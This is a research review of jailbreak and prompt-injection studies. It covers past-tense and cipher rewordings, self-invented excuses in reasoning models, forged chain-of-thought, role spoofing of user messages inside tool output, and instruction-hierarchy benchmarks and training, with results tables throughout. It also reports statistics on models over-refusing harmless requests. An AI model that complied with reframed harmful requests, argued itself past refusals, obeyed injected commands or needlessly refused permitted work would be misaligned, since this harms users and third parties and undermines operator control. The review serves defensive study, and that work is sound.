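Very slight changes of wording can defeat refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that models often answered harmful requests when these were reworded as questions about how people did something in the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 past-tense versions of each of 100 harmful requests, and counted an attack as a success if GPT-4 judged that any of the 20 drew a harmful answer. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

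| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Allowing 20 attempts favours the attacker, but a single past-tense rewording succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The measured success rate also depended on the judge, and with a stricter one it was 65% for GPT-4o after 20 attempts.

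These models are old, and the result is now useful mainly for studying why the past tense worked. Unfamiliar wording can't fully explain it, because the future tense worked less well than the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may have contained more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history. The model fails to recognise the harm under the first explanation, but under the second it recognises the harm and accepts historical interest as a reason to answer.

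There is some evidence for each. The attack was weakest on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that make the harm recognizable in any tense. This fits a failure of recognition. But o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, often acknowledged that a request might be harmful and then continued because the question was historical. Its answers also tended to be less specific. A question about how people once did something asks for less than a set of instructions, so a general account may be a reasonable reply.

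Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, then tested it on harmful behaviours it had not seen in training. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, the attack success rate was 24% and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests. The method also requires developers to know about the past-tense phrasing before they train against it.

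### The attention heads behind the tense change

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the parts of a model that make the tense change work. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

One study compared requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. For each set, the researchers estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference between the two tenses. They multiplied the change in the sending component's output by the effect of a small change at that connection on the model's answer, averaged over steps between the two versions of the request. The suspected causes of the attack's success were attention heads that stood out only when it had worked.

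Setting the output of these heads to zero lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The heads contribute to the failure, but most of it remained without them. Simple classifiers trained on single heads in Llama 3.1 could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm and that the tense signal stops the refusal from starting. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because removing the heads would have the same effect if those heads had made the request seem less harmful.

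Their remedy has two stages. First they learn multipliers that rescale each head's output, entry by entry, so that the model refuses the past-tense requests. Then they fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, and remove the multipliers afterwards. As in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the intervention is present only during training. Here it should force the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads.

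| Model | Attack success before | After | Harmless prompts refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

The harmless prompts come from the hard subset of *OR-Bench* (2024), which contains requests that look harmful but aren't. Park and colleagues say their method minimises over-refusal, but this is true only compared with harsher alternatives. For example, ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusals eliminated the attack on Qwen2.5 but made the model refuse 98.5% of these prompts.

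The treated Llama model also resisted two unrelated attacks better, with success rates falling from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. Its refusal mechanism may be sturdier, or it may just be refusing more requests in general, since it now refuses two thirds of borderline harmless ones.

### Purposes that the model invents

The user usually supplies the innocent-sounding reason for a harmful request, such as writing a novel or testing a security system. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, can invent such a reason themselves. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this.

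The study covered nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, from several families including Qwen, Llama and Phi. Their developers had taken safety-trained models and trained them further on subjects such as mathematics and code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models complied less than 5% of the time and the reasoning versions 60–95%. Even vague, general guidance could count as compliance. Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for a chain of thought with at least one sentence in which the model reasoned its way out of refusing. This occurred in 20–60% of the cases where the reasoning models complied, so the rest must have had other causes.

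These models could still identify harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

However, the model's judgement could change as it reasoned. Yong and Bach examined 102 hand-checked cases from one model, s1.1-7B, and measured two directions in its activations, one for its tendency to comply and one for how harmful it judged the request to be. To isolate the excuse's effect, they went back to the point just before it and regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse.

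| Next sentence in the reasoning | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Invents an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the sentence caused the difference. Guesses that the user meant well lowered perceived harm the most (−4.1), and speculation about legal exceptions lowered it the least (−1.9). Adding the perceived-harm direction back after an excuse made the model refuse more often. A purpose can therefore reduce refusals partly by making a request seem less harmful to the model. A model may classify a request correctly at the start but rate it as less harmful by the time it answers.

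The excuses are probably not the whole cause even where they appear. The extra training had already made s1.1-7B much more inclined to comply by the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning, so some excuses may only accompany a decision that was already likely. But Yong and Bach found that attaching the sentences to harmful requests also overcame refusals in the original Qwen model and in a model from another family, so the excuses do have some effect of their own.

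To fix this, Yong and Bach repeated the training of s1.1-7B with only 50 examples of safety reasoning added to the original 1,000 science and puzzle examples. Each added example was based on AI companies' published usage policies. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and science, though those tests would not have shown whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

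Protection was weaker against disguised requests. Past-tense versions succeeded 16.8% of the time, down from 88.6%, and a large collection of varied jailbreaks succeeded 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. More examples of the same kind may not help much. For a Llama model, the varied jailbreaks succeeded 24.6% of the time after training with 50 safety examples and 21.4% with the full set of 1,000. Yong and Bach conclude that the training needs to include adversarial requests as well as plain ones.

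The retrained model also still produced excuses for complying in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused anyway. Its tendency to comply had weakened, so the excuses were no longer enough to make it comply.

### Ciphers and the ability that survives them

An encoded request is useful to an attacker only if the model can decode it and still do the task well. Researchers call the loss of ability under an attack the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who were trying to break real safeguards.

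The researchers applied the jailbreaks to harmless biology questions with known answers to measure ability separately from refusal. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. The relative loss is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% would be a loss of 25%.

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, set to think as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. Role-play and injected instructions reduced performance very little in every model above Haiku. Losses were greater on questions that required more reasoning, at 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that the model had to do by itself,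 even a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards lost 40% on average.

In the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to follow encoded requests at all, which gave it some accidental protection. The newer results suggest that this protection disappears as models improve. Because they come from harmless questions, they don't show that ciphers defeat refusals more often in stronger models. A model that reads a cipher easily is also more likely to recognise what the message asks for.

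A separate filter may fail to interpret text that the main model understands. Some elaborate ciphers got past Anthropic's classifiers 52–92% of the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Most other jailbreaks rarely got through. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that leaves the question readable and puts machine-discovered text in front of it. It evaded the filter on 92–100% of attempts with 25 harmful prompts and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Developers therefore can't assume that an attack that gets past the filter will also make the model's answer much worse.

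### Tasks in pieces

Evidence on task-splitting is weaker. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes one method that rewrites a harmful request as a series of reasoning steps and another that elicits the harmful content through a story told over several turns, with near-perfect reported success. But a story also gives the request a purpose, and after a few turns the conversation contains the model's own cooperative answers. Neither result shows that splitting the task caused the success. A cleaner test would present the same parts without a story, once in a single message and once in separate conversations.

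If a user splits a harmful request into innocent parts and sends each in a separate conversation, better training may not help. The model has no reason to refuse any single part, and only a system that compares conversations could detect the pattern.

There is better evidence that a harmful request can get past safety training when it is presented as a different kind of task. Uppaal and colleagues wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and checked whether each model stayed safe on all three. Models stayed safe most often when the user asked for a plan or procedure, and much less often when the user wanted an explanation or help with a fault. An explanation of why something fails can contain much of the same information as a set of instructions without looking like one.

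### When the context is genuine

A nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a sedative is lethal. If their messages are identical, a model that sees only the text can't treat them differently. If the nurse mentions her job, her unverified claim is only a weak reason to help, and it is weaker the more readily poisoners would say the same.

By Bayes' rule, a user's claim multiplies the odds of bad intent by the ratio P(claim | bad intent) / P(claim | honest). Suppose nurses mention their job in half of such questions, while poisoners pretend to be nurses in a tenth of theirs. The claim then cuts the odds of bad intent to a fifth of what they were. If poisoners learn that the claim works and start making it as often as nurses do, the ratio becomes 1 and the claim no longer changes the odds.

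The right response also depends on how much harm the answer could do. A model can reasonably answer a suspicious question if the answer is printed on the product's packaging, and refuse a probably innocent one if the answer could help someone kill thousands of people. A developer can try to improve the model's judgement about such cases, or make the outcome depend less on guessing who is asking.

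### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to improve a reasoning model's judgement by teaching it the text of its safety rules and training it to think about them before answering. The developer gives a model a prompt and the relevant rules, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model, which is also given the rules, filters out the bad answers. The developer then trains on the prompt, reasoning and answer without the rules, so that the model has to recall them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

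Reasoning gives a model time to decode a cipher or question a cover story, but the self-jailbreaking results show that a model can also use it to invent a cover story of its own. OpenAI used deliberative alignment on its o-series models, including o1-preview, which still answered many harmful requests phrased in the past tense.

Another limit is that knowing the rules helps a model only if something in the request leads it to apply them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, a later model in that series, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two different wordings. In its reasoning, o3 treated the version that resembled an engineering problem as a calculation, and it answered in full, but it considered the policy on weapons when the wording was blunter, and refused.

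A model's answer to the same harmful request can vary from one attempt to the next. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models (0.5 to 14 billion weights) on the policy reasoning of other models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests on which a model had failed, more than half of the eight answers were safe, so a single answer is poor evidence of what a model has learned.

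At the end of the unsafe answers, the trained model's activations were closer to those of the original model, before it was taught safety reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose the one of the eight answers whose activations were least similar to the original model's. This lowered attack success rates by 28–35% of their previous level on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a maths test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. The old behaviour had survived alongside the new reasoning, at least in small models trained on another model's reasoning. Larger models trained on their own reasoning may do better.

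### Limiting the answer

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose a different approach, called safe completions. It trains the model to consider how much harm its answer could do and to rely less on guessing the user's intent. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an alternative.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is r = h · s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful by offering useful alternatives as well as by answering directly. For example, with made-up scores, a detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules earns 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

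Intent still matters somewhat. If a user says outright that they want to hurt someone, the policy requires the model to refuse to give even general information that would otherwise be allowed.

The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. Safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same, but declined slightly on those about illegal activity. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model explained risks or offered alternatives instead of just refusing. In a separate comparison, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found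 the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

Gains were larger between released models. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Graders rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled comparison is a better measure of the method's effect.

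Later tests show that it is hard to limit answers to safe content. Uppaal and colleagues wrote a set of paraphrases for each dual-use prompt. On average across 20 models, the answers were all safe for 53% of the sets, all unsafe for 21%, and mixed for 25%. Small changes in wording mattered even for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, although a model that judges the content of its answer should be less sensitive to wording than one that judges the asker.

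When a model stayed on the risky topic but kept its answer high-level, graders judged 58% of the answers unsafe, about the same as when it answered directly (52%). When it turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% were unsafe. Models may have chosen high-level answers for the riskier prompts, which would make that approach look worse than it is. Even so, leaving out the steps doesn't necessarily remove the dangerous information, because an explanation of mechanisms or weak points can be useful by itself.

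### The cost to honest users

When a model infers intent from wording, it can refuse harmless questions. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but the word "kill" can trigger a refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the rate of these mistaken refusals depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of the safe prompts in one benchmark and Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.4%, but a model that refuses few safe prompts in one benchmark may refuse far more in another.

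Stricter models don't always refuse more harmless requests. OR-Bench tested 32 models and, according to the summary in *BioTIER* (2026), found a strong correlation between blocking toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. OR-Bench deliberately uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which may be why the correlation was strong. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation across 72 models that gave instructions to a simulated care robot. On average, those models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. *BioTIER* also cites work in which training on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making models less safe.

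Safe completions can fail legitimate users without refusing them. If a nurse asks for a dose and gets only general advice, a count of refusals would miss the problem. *OR-Bench* itself calls refusal "a false binary". Uppaal and colleagues therefore scored helpfulness directly, giving unsafe answers zero. On dual-use prompts, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63 out of 1, and the average was 0.48. Most of the loss came from unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task safely, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version.

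## Formatting, position and labels that lend text authority

When a user reframes a harmful request, the model may misjudge its purpose, but the request clearly came from the user. A model can also misjudge who is speaking. It might ignore a command that it takes to be part of a web page, but carry out the same command when the text looks like a message from its user.

### How a model works out who is speaking

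An application stores a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives a single stream of tokens. A chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules, joins the messages and marks where each one starts and ends. Modern templates mark these boundaries with special tokens that nothing else can produce. If a web page contains the same characters, the software turns them into ordinary text tokens. The token that opens a message is followed by a word for the message's chat role, such as "user" or "tool".

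A model could therefore find the true source of a passage simply by going back to the last real opening token and reading the role word after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) argues that a two-layer network could do this. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn this method. In normal conversations, user messages look like requests, tool output looks like data, the system prompt comes first, and the role tags agree with all of these cues. A model that guessed the role from wording or position would therefore almost always be right. It would go wrong only when those cues conflicted with the tags, and an attacker can create such conflicts.

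In format-based priority, a model gives text authority because of its style, position or label. This can come from a failure of perception, where the model mistakes the text's source for a more trusted one, or a failure of obedience, where it identifies the source correctly but follows the text anyway. The reply may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that mistakes a web page for its user may already be applying the instruction hierarchy correctly, in which case more training on the hierarchy would not help.

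### Forged reasoning

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, designed an attack that should work only if the model mistakes the user's text for its own reasoning. Training teaches reasoning models to act on the conclusions of their chain of thought. In the attack, another model writes a passage that imitates this reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker sends the passage and the request together in one ordinary user message. A model that recognised the passage as the user's should treat it as an unsupported claim.

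Ye and colleagues tried the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. When asked plainly, the models complied 0–4% of the time. With forged reasoning, they complied about 60% of the time on average, with rates above 80% for o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models and 17–52% for three versions of GPT-5. The attack also succeeded 74–92% of the time on three models from other developers. All of these models date from 2025, and the researchers expect later training to teach models to recognize this particular attack.

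Two variations help to explain why it worked. In the first, the forged passage gave an absurd reason for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons, so success evidently did not depend on the quality of the argument. In the second, a model rewrote each passage in ordinary prose but kept the argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open models, turning the fragmentary sentences into normal ones cut success to 26%, and replacing only the phrase "The user" cut it to 42%.

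Style mattered, but these results alone don't establish that the models mistook the passage for their own reasoning. They might have learned that text in this style is usually followed by compliance, whoever wrote it. Distinguishing these explanations required a measure of the text's perceived source that did not depend on the models' replies.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which use a model's activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. Real conversations are poor training data for such a probe because user messages both have user tags and sound like users, so the probe could learn to recognise questions and requests instead of the tags.

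Ye and colleagues avoided this confound by taking passages from web pages and similar text and wrapping each one in every role's tags in turn. The passage was identical in each version, so the probe had to identify the role from the tags. Some templates put extra text before the passage, so the researchers added filler to the other versions to keep the passage's position from indicating the role. For a token with activations h, the probe gives a probability P(role | h) for each role. They call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, and the probability of the user role "Userness".

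The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes on gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags and 83% with all the tags removed. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning again scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probes had learned to detect tags but were responding to style, which suggests that the model encodes tags and style in much the same way.

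That was one conversation on one model. The broader test used 200 conversations and four open models. It put users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains text that imitates a user's message.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
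| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 points, but wording had a much larger effect. These models may also store the true source in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

Perceived role also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues measured 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half with forged reasoning in its original style and half with the rewritten version. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest. The forged passages had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

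In a later experiment on ordinary prompt injection, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a file of passwords and keys. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some stated that the command was from a user or a tool, some imitated the message formats of other models, and some added only irrelevant text. In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command had the lowest Userness and 70% where it had the highest.

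In a regression that held the claimed role fixed, Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted attack success. Its coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. The relationship therefore can't be explained only by templates that claim to speak for the user being better attacks. This is good evidence for role confusion, though some wordings might raise Userness and compliance independently. A more direct test would change the internal signal while keeping the text the same.

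Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, came closer to such a test in small open models. They defined role differently, as whether a command was there for the model to carry out or was only text to process, such as part of a note it was asked to summarise. A probe could distinguish the two even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks found in the probe's training data. Its AUROC was about 0.92, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data about 92% of the time.

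In Qwen2.5 7B, they then copied activations from one prompt to another along only the direction that separated instructions from data. This changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, but never at layers 8 to 16. The direction evidently affects behaviour, but it can't mark only role, because both prompts in this test were genuine instructions and differed only in which tool they called for.

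### Cases where tags change behaviour

Moving identical text to another role can change what a model does with it, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries dissolve inside a model is too strong as a general claim.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning about a maths or logic problem, then asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they put the identical claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of saved memory in the system message. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these other placements raised the rejection rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama 3.3 70B on maths, the rate rose from zero to 87% when the claim appeared as a saved memory.

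Repeating a claim might help just by drawing attention to it. But when the researchers repeated it inside the model's reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points. They also tried different wrappers on Qwen2.5 72B:

| How the wrong claim appeared | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in plain brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated in a wrapper with no role | 40.0% |
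| Repeated as a memory in the system message | 70.0% |

Up to 23 of the 53 points come from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and the other 30 come from the role and the memory label. The label accounts for some of those 30, because a nonsense word in place of "memory" was less effective in the same system message.

These experiments had only 30 problems per combination, and they measured whether the model pointed out the error. Models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the error, and final answers improved little. A reverse test, more relevant to forged reasoning, used maths problems that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly. The model adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. An attacker who can make outside text pass for the model's reasoning can therefore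 make it much more likely to adopt a false claim. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust the memory without checking also raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

Tags may have mattered more in these experiments because a bare claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" has little style of its own. Models also differ. Edelman and colleagues asked several models whether a given snippet came from a tool. One test combined misleading wording with genuine structure. The other used random text, so the wording gave no clue, and added imitation markers that suggested the wrong source. Misleading wording rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more easily fooled by wording. The finding that style overrides tags therefore describes some models well, but others rely mainly on structure and can't reliably tell real markers from copies.

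An attacker can use both cues at once. Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing and tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. They put a fake user message with a malicious instruction in a tool's output, and for comparison had the real user give the same instruction.

| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the fake message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
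| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models obeyed the fake user almost as often as the real one. Opus 5 obeyed the fake user only 29.7% of the time, because it tended not to carry out these instructions for anyone. The set-up favoured the attacker because the injected text could contain any characters, whereas a real tool might filter out imitation markers.

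Spoofing of this kind does not by itself defeat a refusal. If a model won't tell its user how to build a bomb, an attacker gains nothing by impersonating the user. Forged reasoning is more likely to defeat a refusal because it imitates the reasoning in which the model decides whether to refuse.

### Position, role and label tested separately

Models do poorly on several benchmarks that measure whether they follow the instruction hierarchy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reviews these benchmarks. *IHEval* (2025) has 3,538 examples, and the best open model it tested resolved 48% of the conflicts between instructions correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that attributing an instruction to a chief executive in the text influenced models more than putting it in the system role. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found that models that reliably favour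 the system over the user are not necessarily good at resisting instructions in tool output.

These benchmarks mostly can't explain the failures, because changing an instruction's source usually changes several things at once. A system prompt, for example, comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, and any of these might be why a model ignores it. Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark, WhoWins, that varies an instruction's position, role and label while keeping its text fixed.

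Each of its 1,080 scenarios contains conflicting instructions that no reply can satisfy all at once. In one, the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different capitalization style for the same data. Code checks which instruction the reply followed. The researchers tested 14 open models, with 0.6 billion to 122 billion weights, and ran the Qwen models with reasoning both on and off. The resulting 26 versions produced 1,887,356 scored replies. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

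| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The effect of instruction order depended heavily on whether the instructions were in the same message. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the model usually followed the first in every version. Splitting them into two messages reduced how often it followed the first by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 of the 26 versions it then followed the later one more often. A benchmark that puts both instructions into a single prompt may therefore misrepresent how an agent handles a conversation.

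When instructions conflicted, the Qwen models usually didn't follow the operator's rule at the start of the conversation, although the hierarchy ranks it highest. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, usually followed the operator's rule when they acted, but they often took no action. Counting every usable reply, the larger model followed the operator 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%.

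To separate the effect of role from that of label, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's line either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message, with the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment". In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models were 6 to 49 points less likely to follow the operator's line when it was in the real system message, and this held in all 26 versions. The line's position may account for this apparent reversal of the hierarchy, because the chat templates also put tool descriptions in the system or developer turn, so the line sat next to them in one case and after them in the other. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools, and for gpt-oss the real role raised the operator's success in those tasks by 11 to 14 points.

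Ye and colleagues used their probes on gpt-oss-20b to measure "Systemness", the probability that a token belongs to the system role. In shuffled conversations without tags, the earliest text scored close to 100%, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A correctly tagged system message inserted 100 tokens in scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Ye and colleagues infer that early text inherits the system's authority whatever its tag. WhoWins also provides a check on their claims about position.

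If so, models should generally follow the earlier instruction. They did when both instructions were in the same message, but often didn't when the instructions were in separate messages. The gpt-oss results are the hardest to reconcile with this account, since both studies used gpt-oss-20b. When Laddha and colleagues sent the developer message last, both gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of conflicts, compared with 54–63% for the same labelled text in a user message. The models also followed the developer message more often when it came last than when it came first. Its authority therefore didn't depend on coming early, and using the real developer role increased compliance considerably.

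The studies may disagree because they measured different things. A probe score measures how much a token resembles system text, but a model may follow more recent instructions for other reasons. Ye and colleagues also measured the system role, whereas Laddha and colleagues used the developer role in gpt-oss. The ratio of Systemness to Userness did help predict which of two conflicting instructions gpt-oss-20b would follow. Its AUROC was 0.74 on 160 examples, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. Perceived role and recency probably both influence which instruction a model follows.

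WhoWins bears only indirectly on refusals. Most of its conflicts concern file locations, formats and similar choices. Only 120 scenarios offer the option to refuse, and those involve harmless actions such as clearing a temporary folder. A refusal learned in safety training also has no position in the prompt, so the results are most relevant to safety rules that an operator writes into the system message. WhoWins does not test whether a later user message would displace such a rule as easily as it displaces a rule about capital letters, or whether the model would give the safety rule more weight because of its subject.

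### Training models to follow the hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models the ranking directly. They generated examples in which lower-ranking instructions either agreed or conflicted with higher-ranking ones, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the compatible instructions and ignore the conflicting ones. Without the compatible examples, a model could score well by ignoring every instruction in a lower-ranking message.

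A model trained on balanced examples can still learn shortcuts. If the trusted instruction always comes at the start, the model can learn to obey whatever comes first in the input. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models relied on the type of task and closeness to the start of the input instead of the role. Such a model would pass a test that used the same layout as its training data.

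More recent work has tried to make shortcuts less profitable. In IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on conflicts that a program could score. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers write a task with a high-ranking instruction, such as a rule never to use a certain word, and a program that checks whether a reply obeys it. They leave a gap for a lower-ranking message.
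2. An attacking model fills the gap with a message meant to make the trained model break the rule. It tests the message on the current version of that model, sees the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. The trained model writes several replies to the final version. Training favours those that pass the check.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, so the model can't succeed by memorising a fixed list of them. Some tasks also contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing these counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score for handling permitted requests fell from 95% to 83%.

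In the most demanding test, 127 people tried to break the models and could refine their attacks after each failure. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When the system message contained safety rules, training also reduced unsafe behaviour on harmful requests from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness held steady. The training tasks had not included jailbreaks for harmful content, because a program can't reliably grade them. This is some evidence that learning to resolve harmless conflicts carries over to refusals, at least when the safety rule is in the prompt.

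When Guo and colleagues trained another model specifically to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed. The improved model's chat answers were also preferred over those of OpenAI's older o1 less often than before, with the rate falling from 71% to 66%. On one set of conversations, the model's correct handling of conflicts between system and user rose from 84% to 95%, but its handling of conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The model may have become better at resisting users without becoming better at ranking sources in general.

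*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes another approach to shortcuts. It pairs two instructions for processing a text and runs a program for each to produce two competing replies. The model then learns to prefer one reply over the other. Both replies are competent, and the instructions are ordinary editing requests with little suspicious wording for the model to memorise.

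### Whether training teaches the source or familiar attacks

A model that has learned to track sources should obey a command from its user and ignore the same command in a web page, however the attacker words or formats it. If it has instead learned what attacks look like, it will miss unfamiliar attacks and reject harmless text that resembles familiar ones. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports both errors in agents trained to resist injections. The agents tended to miss attacks that lacked the trigger words from their training, and they rejected harmless content that contained those words.

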